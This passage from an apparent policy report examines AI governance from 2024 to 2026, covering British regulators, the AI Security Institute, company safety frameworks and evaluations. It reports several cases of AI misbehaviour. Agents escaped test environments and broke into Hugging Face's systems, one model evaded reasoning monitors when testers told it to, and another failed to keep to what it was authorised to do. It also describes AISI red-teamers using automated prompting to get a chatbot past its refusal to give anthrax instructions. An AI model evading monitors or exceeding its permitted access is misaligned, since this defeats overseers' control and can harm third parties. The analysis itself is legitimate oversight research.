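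Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. Outside experts disagreed about how autonomous it was, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The skeptics have a point about the evidence, since the estimate of AI's share of the work comes from Anthropic, which sells the product. The phrase "without substantial human intervention" is also generous, because people chose the targets and approved key steps.

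Even if Anthropic overstated the agent's independence, the timing of its disclosure makes the case useful for judging institutions. The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities, but it told the public only on 13 November. Bengio and colleagues wrote in their October update that AI systems still had significant weaknesses in carrying out whole attacks without human guidance. That judgement may have been fair, but they made it before the most relevant case was public.

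### Companion chatbots

Harm from companion chatbots was easier to foresee. In April 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warned that users could become emotionally dependent on an assistant and less able to make free decisions. The paper said this could happen unintentionally or because a company had designed the assistant's personality to keep people engaged. It recommended that developers not intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependence. *The AI risk repository*, a catalogue published that August, also listed emotional dependence and withdrawal from human relationships.

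No session at the 2024 summit was devoted to the risks of AI companions, and the international report of January 2025 had no section on them. By October 2025, about 18 months after academics had warned of the danger, some companion services claimed tens of millions of active users, and an update by Bengio and colleagues cited reported cases of self-harm. These cases do not establish how common the harm is or how much of it chatbots caused, and the update also notes that companions might reduce loneliness and depression.

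Existing tools are poorly suited to detecting dependence on chatbots. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that a single supportive reply may be appropriate. Dependence shows up over many conversations, for example when someone finds it hard to stop or puts the chatbot ahead of other people. A test that scores replies one at a time would miss it. In November 2026 the researchers still considered detection a substantial challenge.

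### Which challenges people foresaw, and who was responsible

The table compares expectations at the end of 2024 with what happened. The outcomes for model size, jobs and synthetic media come from Bengio and colleagues.

| Expected development | What happened | Date | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet year for technical advances | o3 and R1 showed a second route to stronger models | December 2024 and January 2025 | No, although the international report allowed for rapid progress |
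| Smaller models | Developers published the four largest models yet, while reasoning became cheaper | 2025 | Only the gain in efficiency |
| Useful agents | Agents did well on some long programming tasks and poorly in simulated offices | 2025 | Partly |
| Job losses | Total employment and wages changed little, with possible losses among young workers | By October 2025 | Too early to say, as the forecast runs to 2030 |
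| More convincing synthetic media | Generated video became harder to tell from real footage | By October 2025 | Yes |
| AI-assisted hacking | An agent did much of the work in an espionage campaign | September to November 2025 | Yes, but forecasters underestimated the pace |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Companion services grew, and reports of self-harm followed | By October 2025 | Yes, by researchers |

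Companion chatbots are the clearest example of a problem that people had identified but that no institution was clearly responsible for. techUK's 2025 summit acknowledged the gap in legal coverage about 20 months after the first of those papers. The failure was mainly a lack of mandate, so waiting for a better forecast would not have helped.

Responsibility for dealing with hacking was more complicated. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on defending networks, had predicted that AI would almost certainly make attacks more effective by 2027. But the signs of the 2025 campaign were in how Anthropic's product was being used, and in its account the company mentions no outside body that was monitoring that use. A public agency could therefore understand the danger and still depend on the developer to report an attack.

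Ofcom, the communications regulator, was at least partly responsible for synthetic media. At the 2024 summit it described a project that taught people in deprived areas how news is made. Such teaching is worthwhile but does little to stop fraud, and deepfake fraud was still a pressing concern at the summit a year later.

Most people at the summit underestimated the speed of change. They had named agents, job losses and convincing fakes, but expected to have time during adoption to turn principles into practice. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated that some frontier risks were already materialising, with documented harms. Bengio's team had decided in 2025 that one publication a year was too slow, and had begun to issue shorter updates between editions.

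## British regulators and the AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

Companion chatbots had no clear regulator in Britain because ministers decided in 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators, each in its own field, rather than create a new AI regulator or pass a general AI law. In the same year they set up AISI to test the most capable models, but gave it no power to regulate them. Both decisions still stood in December 2026.

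### How Britain divided the work

A government white paper of March 2023 set out five principles for regulators to apply: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Ministers gave the principles no legal force, so regulators could apply them only through powers Parliament had already granted for other purposes, such as protecting personal data or supervising banks.

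Because these purposes overlap online, four regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ofcom founded it in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) joined a year later. They share research and plan joint work, and in 2024 they opened a trial service that let a company put one question to all four and receive one answer. The forum has no legal powers and cannot order a member to take a case. It is therefore much more useful for problems that fall to two regulators than for problems that fall to none.

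### What each regulator can do about a frontier model

The ICO enforces data protection law, which applies when a developer trains a model on personal data and when a chatbot collects more of it. It can demand information, order a company to stop processing data, and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. In October 2023 it sent a preliminary notice to Snap about My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, because it suspected the company had not properly assessed the privacy risks to children. Snap produced a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024.

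That was a real intervention in a product built on a frontier model, but it concerned privacy. In summer 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and reached outside organisations, the ICO told Reuters that it was "monitoring developments closely", according to IT Pro's *Reports*. The ICO had just announced plans for a sandbox that would relax parts of data protection law for companies testing new ideas.

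The CMA deals with mergers, market power and unfair treatment of consumers. It examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for more than a year and concluded in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. Even a full investigation would have assessed competition, and a competitive market can still produce a dangerous model.

The FCA supervises banks and insurers that use AI. It can hold a bank responsible for bad advice from the bank's chatbot, but it does not license the developer of the underlying model. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical supplier to the financial system, which allows the financial regulators to set rules for that company's services. The rules are meant to keep payments and markets running. Of the four regulators, Ofcom can impose the largest fines for online harm, up to 10% of worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act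 2023, but only for the kinds of service the Act covers.

At a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing in February 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whether any regulator could stop a dangerous system before its release (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He gave one example, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions that an organisation must meet before it automates certain decisions about people. He said that in most other areas, regulators check compliance after release.

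### A harm that falls between them

Suppose an adult talks to a companion chatbot for five hours a day and finds it hard to stop. The FCA has no role. The ICO can examine what the company does with the conversations, and the CMA can act if the company misleads the user about the price or applies unfair pressure to renew a subscription. Neither regulates the source of the harm, a chatbot personality that the company may have designed to keep people talking.

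A chatbot that talks to one person and does no live searching can fall outside Ofcom's remit under the Online Safety Act, which covers services where users interact with each other, search services and pornography sites. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ministers were seeking powers through the Crime and Policing Bill to close this gap. He called the gap a theoretical possibility because he thought the Act already covered most of the risk from chatbots. The committee's chair, Lord Alton, responded by citing the case of a young person who had died by suicide after consulting AI about how to do it.

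Extending the Act would help in a case like that one, because Narayan's department had already made self-harm and suicide content a priority, which obliges platforms to look for it. It would probably do little for the adult with the five-hour habit, because the Act's main duties concern illegal content and children's safety, and a friendly chatbot that an adult cannot stop using is not illegal.

No one in government seems to have searched systematically for other gaps of this kind. In 2023, a Commons committee had asked for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked Narayan at the same hearing whether this analysis existed, he replied that he hadn't seen a single study covering AI as a whole. Officials had looked at online safety, found a gap and acted on it. He agreed he could be confident only about the harms within his department's remit.

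### The case for relying on existing regulators

The best argument for the British design is that harm depends on context. A model that summarises documents is harmless in most marketing offices, but a hospital that relies on its summaries to set drug doses could kill someone. The health regulator understands doses, and a general AI regulator might not. Narayan similarly argued that governments regulate better when they can name a particular harm. He compared AI to the internet, or to statistical methods, which nobody approves before use.

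Chakrabarti preferred a comparison with medicines, which can also do good or harm but need approval first. Several witnesses had told her committee that the best time to manage the risk was during design and development. They have a point about frontier models, which can be hazardous before any sector regulator has a reason to examine them. The comparison with the internet is also less reassuring than Narayan intended, because Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until about three decades after the public began using the web.

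Supporters of the design also say that existing regulators already have the expertise. The FCA's staff have spent years learning how firms mis-sell loans, and a new body would need years to catch up, but few of those staff know how to examine a large AI model. In February 2024 the government announced a one-off £10 million, shared among all regulators, to improve their AI skills. AISI's annual budget is more than six times as large. At the February 2026 hearing Narayan mentioned a newer fund for the same purpose and a significant increase in Ofcom's hiring of machine-learning engineers, but he gave no figure for the increase. He admitted he worried that automation would help offenders sooner than it helped the people pursuing them.

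Specialists are scarce, so it is reasonable to keep them in one place and have them advise everyone else. AISI does talk to Ofcom, but it can only share its knowledge. If its researchers told Ofcom that a new model could shut down a hospital's network, Ofcom would have no general power to keep that model off the market.

Ministers have also argued that laws passed early become outdated. For example, a law that applied only above a certain amount of computing power used in training would have missed part of the progress from reasoning models, which also improve by doing more computation when they answer. Narayan told the committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit what was coming. He favoured sandboxes and quick, targeted changes.

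That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute, since Parliament can create a power and let a regulator update the details. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that early laws to protect children in mills achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four factory inspectors. He concluded that laws need institutions with the expertise to enforce them. His example also supports having a statute, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills. AISI has over a hundred technical experts but no legal right of entry.

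### What the AI Security Institute does

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature from spring 2026, describes some of these experts at work near Parliament Square. Four of them tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused to give the ingredients, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave them the materials and instructions. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that AISI passes such findings to the chatbot's maker, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

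The institute also examines whether models can carry out cyberattacks and whether people might lose control of them. It publishes research, distributes free testing software that other countries' institutes use, and shares its findings with the National Cyber Security Centre and the intelligence agencies. About ten countries have since set up similar bodies.

For a public body, AISI is well funded. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts its annual budget at about £66 million, following an award of £240 million in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets about $10 million a year. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. They also work under strict non-disclosure agreements. These probably reassure companies that hand over unreleased models, but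 they mean the public learns only what the institute and the companies agree to publish.

When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, ministers said it would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Narayan, who took office later, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the name reflected AI's growing importance for national security and might have helped to attract a certain kind of recruit. The new name fitted most of the work AISI was already doing. It also made clear that the best-equipped public testers in the country would not examine the recruitment software or welfare algorithms that had worried most people at the Digital Ethics Summits.

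### How the institute gets its models

AISI gets models by asking developers for them. Two years after Greg Clark's Commons committee raised its concern that the institute had not been given some models, its access looked much better. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

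At the Business and Trade Committee's July 2026 hearing, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard complained that Britain was relying on the goodwill of the Americans. He also said that AISI had too little time with some models to finish its tests. Narayan disputed this and offered to send the committee details of the evaluations. He said that AISI had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States used the law to obtain models before release, and only Britain obtained them at all. He credited skilled staff with this result and saw no reason to switch to another method unless it would work better.

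That argument was strong as long as AISI kept receiving new models. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said that the administration wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

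Anthropic had by then released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to MPs that month, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that it still received models that represented large jumps in ability through its "trusted relationships".

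The White House then reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days without access and conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged position for granted. They recommend that it rely less on early access and do more to support private testing firms and research on verification.

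Clark's committee had worried in 2024 that companies might refuse testing. By 2026 the companies were mostly willing, but the US government was an obstacle. A British law making testing a condition of sale in Britain would have helped only up to a point. It would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. For models that companies wanted to sell to British customers, it would have given them a commercial reason to press Washington for permission.

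### The October 2026 packages

The day after the Telegraph's report, the government announced new security measures. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which frontier AI had helped find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. Ministers planned to extend the pilots. Officials would also plan for serious incidents involving AI agents and consider how organisations might report such incidents and near misses. AISI was again evaluating the latest models.

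Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." That was good advice, but he had no legal means to enforce it.

On 24 October the government added funding. Shortly before, organisations around the world had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the main sums for security.

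| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| AISI, for testing, research and technical standards | An additional £120 million |
| Biosecurity, including a new laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats | £165 million |
| A centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| A "National Cyber Shield" of AI-based defences | £60 million |

The extra £120 million equals nearly two years of AISI's budget at the 2026 rate. It will pay for more staff and computing power, which were already the institute's strengths, but it gives AISI no right to see a model. The Treasury's list includes no funding for the ICO, the CMA, the FCA or Ofcom.

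OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their AI models, twice what the government is putting into the laboratory. The credits do not go to AISI and may well speed up useful research, but the government is still accepting large gifts from two companies whose models its own institute is supposed to judge.

### The bill that did not arrive

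In the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate in 2025 to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. If he had done so, AISI would have had some legal claim to access new models before the White House made its request.

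In June 2025 he postponed the bill to a later session of Parliament so that it could include other subjects, such as copyright. Under his successor, Liz Kendall, the emphasis moved to closing particular gaps. In February 2026 Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had seen no reason to reform AISI's institutional design, because its access to models was unparalleled.

In July he told the Business and Trade Committee that he did not rule out putting AISI's access on a statutory footing, and in August he told Reuters that the government would look at compulsory testing if it seemed the right mechanism. By October his position was that "we will legislate wherever necessary". The closest thing to a proposal was a promise to explore changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including agents that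 evade human control. That bill had a different main purpose, and ministers had yet to work out the details.

Narayan gave his best reason for caution in July, when Maynard asked him whether Britain could stop the release of a dangerous model. "We cannot stop those models," he replied, and added that nobody could stop the capable models that Chinese developers publish for anyone to copy. He wanted Britain to focus on making hospitals, companies and infrastructure harder to attack. He is right about published weights, but a regulator could still bar companies that keep their models on their own servers from selling access in Britain, at least until they had dealt with a problem.

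In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It asked for a bill in the next session, according to the Society for Computers & Law. At the end of the month Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told MPs that AI could outrun people's ability to control it. He was relying on a letter in which AISI warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street. There was still no frontier AI bill at the start of December, nearly two and a half years after the King's Speech.

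### Scores on the six tests

| Test | The four regulators | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Partial: each has its own field, but none covers the model itself | Partial: it studies risks but does not decide which ones are acceptable |
| Access to information | Partial: they can demand documents within their fields | Fail: access is often excellent but depends on consent |
| Ability to measure | Weak: few specialists and little dedicated money | Pass: probably the best of any public body |
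| Power to act | Partial: large fines and orders, mostly after release | Fail: it can only advise |
| Independence | Partial: separate in law, but under pressure to support growth | Partial: no commercial interest, but part of a government department |
| Speed | Weak: they usually act after harm | Partial: it can report within days if it gets the model in time |

In September 2026 the White House preferred that AISI not see new models, and for a while AISI had no way to insist on seeing them. This supports the verdict on AISI's access, despite the many models it has seen.

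Independence is the hardest to score. The regulators have their own statutes and boards, yet in January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, because they wanted a stronger focus on growth. In July 2026 ministers were bringing forward a Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill. Narayan had told MPs in February that he wanted to find the overlap between innovation and safety. That is a sensible aim for a minister, but it puts a regulator in an uncomfortable position when it has to choose between the two.

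AISI earns nothing from the models it tests, but it needs their developers to keep cooperating, and a very critical report could put its access to the next model at risk. On the published evidence, this dependence has not made it timid. It has published uncomfortable findings about every leading developer, and its letter to Burnham was unlikely to please a government hoping for growth from AI.

The regulators and AISI could still make up for each other's weaknesses if AISI could warn a regulator with power over the model. It could do this for privacy problems with a children's chatbot, because the ICO has the mandate to act and can impose fines. If a model can break into a hospital's network, AISI can tell the company, the cyber security centre and the Prime Minister, but only the company can stop the release.

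## Company safety frameworks and safety reports, 2023 to 2026

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy for deciding when to hold a model back. It sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Under these policies, each company names the dangers it will look for, tests its own models and interprets the results.

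### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signatories listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Each promised to state the point at which it considered a severe risk intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below that point, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise.

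The promise is strong, but each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, as the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, explains. The signatories said they would consult governments and others on the thresholds, yet a company that set a very high one could keep its promise without ever holding back a model.

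METR counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline. They included ten of the 16 original signatories, although xAI's policy was still a draft. By that count, the other six had published no policy. According to Acosta's *Governing advanced AI in practice*, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a conference that summer that the field was still experimenting.

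### How a framework works, step by step

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a capability if it could plausibly cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not meet the criteria. Emotional dependence on chatbots would also be hard to fit, because it builds up slowly and harms people one at a time.

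OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a goal.

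OpenAI staff then run automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, and they can order slower studies by experts. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

If a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must apply matching safeguards before release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must also apply them during development. The advisory group assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders test the model or comment on the evidence when OpenAI thinks this is warranted.

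In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic made two complaints that turned out to matter in 2026: the High threshold for cybersecurity was vague, and it was unclear how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI had some warning that its models were getting better at hacking, since GPT-5 scored 27% on one set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and a later model scored 76% on the same set in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company began planning as though every new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk.

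GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, received that rating in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the preset scores on all three of the company's hacking tests. In the most realistic test, a simulated network, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI warned that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, since the simulated targets had no active defenders. The company had no definitive proof that the model warranted the rating, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

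Those safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring accounts for signs of hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that suspicious traffic went to a weaker model. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity.

Six months later, on 6 August 2026, the company concluded after several days of tests that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model two days later.

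| | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | High, as a precaution | Critical |
| Main evidence | Passed three in-house tests | Built working attacks on a browser and an operating system from flaws nobody knew about |
| An outside firm's test of long, multi-stage attacks | Solved none | Solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, account monitoring, identity checks | Stronger versions of these, plus encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of its reasoning, and limited access to advanced hacking functions |
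| Effect on development | None reported | Parts delayed for several weeks |

The framework was much less developed at the Critical level, where it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 18 August the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some work on Astra continued in the meantime under the stricter rules.

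OpenAI can argue that a complete halt was no longer necessary because it had specified the safeguards by then, though only in blog posts. That is a fair reading of the text, but it also means the company wrote the standard for its most dangerous model in the same weeks it was trying to meet it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient, without mentioning a new version of the framework.

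### A dispute over what the rules required

The earlier release of GPT-5.3-Codex had already shown how hard it is for outsiders to hold a company to its own safety commitments. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's framework lists for models with High cyber capabilities. Misalignment means behaviour that the developer did not intend, such as a model deceiving the developer's staff.

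OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when strong hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

The critics' reading is more natural. The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in its description of the risk, but its list of required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading does explain why the safeguard exists, since a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to cause trouble alone. But the evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the model's performance in the simulated network suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". An improved model may still fall short of the level that matters, however.

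Whichever reading is right, OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour in the report it published with the model. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and allows fines if they do not. The state's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the law required very little, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

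### What a system card contains and leaves out

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published with the model. For most outsiders, it is the main evidence that a company has followed its framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities, attempts to trick the model into helping with harmful tasks, how the model treats teenagers, and the findings of outside testers.

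Much of the reporting is candid. OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on one hacking benchmark, but warns that the model may have remembered some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor was, because it is less likely to write down anything incriminating. Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to.

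This finding is awkward because reading the model's reasoning is one of the safeguards OpenAI added for Astra. The company regards the model's good behaviour as the first layer of protection and monitoring as the second. It found no attempt by Astra to cheat in a test based on a real break-in, but six days after the release it added a caution to the card that an absence of failures in a test does not establish reliability in other settings.

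The gaps are mostly in the parts an outsider would need to check the company's judgement. The cards for both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra contain only a public summary of the internal report on safeguards. OpenAI withheld the rest because it could help attackers, which is a good reason to keep it from the public but not from a regulator. The Astra card also omits which browser and operating system the model broke into, because the flaws may not yet have been fixed. Its section on training data mentions "diverse datasets" without naming any.

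Udbhav Tiwari of Signal, the messaging service, told the conference that Acosta covered that documentation had become less detailed over several years, partly because companies were sensitive about disclosing limitations. Independent scores from late 2025 also suggest that companies were disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on 100 items, such as whether they disclose their training data and how people use their models. In the 2025 edition, the average across 13 companies was 40 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the items and added companies, so greater secrecy does not explain all of the fall.

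Transparency is only part of safety, and a company could score well on it by publishing alarming results. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies' safety practices on 35 indicators. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. The grades depend on what the experts value, but they are useful for comparing companies.

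### Whether the commitments bind

The clearest evidence against voluntary commitments comes from Anthropic, the first company to make them. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

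A serious argument for such an exception is that if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the danger arrives anyway and the careful company has less influence over it. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk and must announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the rival.

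But an exception for close competition applies when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Amodei said the leading American developers are usually a few months apart. Unless that counts as a significant lead, the exception would apply most of the time.

The companies' conduct later in 2026 was better than one might expect from their documents. During a test that July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that developing and testing a powerful model inside the company had become risky, and that its safeguards had to stay ahead of those risks. It said its response had been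 very expensive and had greatly delayed its research. The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It later announced its pretraining delay. When OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic said its own commitment to safe development had not changed, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

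These pauses are good evidence that the companies will sometimes make real sacrifices for safety, but weaker evidence that their written commitments bind them. Anthropic paused after it had dropped its pledge, so the pledge cannot have been the reason. OpenAI paused for two weeks after a break-in, and no test result or threshold had triggered the pause. Before the break-in, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools, a mistake its framework did not prevent.

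OpenAI's response to Astra's test results is better evidence, because it followed from the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its policy required. OpenAI told the public within a day, whereas a company that wanted to ignore the policy could have called the early results inconclusive and kept testing until after the release.

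OpenAI then went further with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September it shelved the public release, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Holding back a nearly finished product in a close race is expensive, so this is probably the most convincing case of restraint so far.

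Critics reply that in each case the developer set the threshold, ran the test and judged the result. This is a good objection, but it does not mean the developer always judges in its own favour. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI gave the model the more serious rating based on its own experts' findings. In February, OpenAI had also chosen the higher rating for GPT-5.3-Codex when the evidence was incomplete, which Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called a conservative posture.

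A high rating constrains a company less if the company also decides what the rating requires. Outsiders could read that Astra was rated Critical, but they had to take OpenAI's word that its safeguards were sufficient, because the company kept the full report on them internal. For the same reason, they cannot compare the decisions to release Astra and to shelve its successor, though both may have been right.

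### Self-governance on the six tests

| Test | Developers' own frameworks |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Partial: they cover the model itself, which British regulators do not, but each company chooses which harms count |
| Access to information | Pass: the company has the model, its training records and the logs of its use |
| Ability to measure | Partial: excellent staff and computing power, but no settled way to measure some capabilities, such as long-range autonomy |
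| Power to act | Pass: it can stop a training run or a release without asking anyone |
| Independence | Fail: the people who decide work for the company that would profit from the release |
| Speed | Partial: it can act within hours of a finding, but OpenAI reached the Critical level before it had finished the rules for it |

These scores are nearly the reverse of those for AISI, which fails on access and power to act but has no commercial interest in the outcome. They apply to the best-prepared companies, and a developer with no framework would score worse on mandate and probably on speed.

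The pass on power to act reflects a company's ability to do more than any regulator can, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both used this power. But a company that can stop work on its own authority can also resume it. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August because the run met security requirements that the company had written itself that summer.

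## Technical tools for testing and tracing AI, 2025 and 2026

Safety frameworks and testing institutes both depend on evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI could rate Astra Critical only because it could measure hacking ability, and AISI can tell ministers little about a new model until its examiners have tested it. The tests improved considerably in 2025 and 2026, but the models improved faster. By mid-2026, METR and AISI both had trouble measuring the strongest models.

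### How to build an evaluation

METR publishes most of its method for measuring time horizons. It starts by choosing tasks, and in January 2026 it had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score the result. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. Clear specifications and automatic scoring make the results repeatable, but most real work is messier. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

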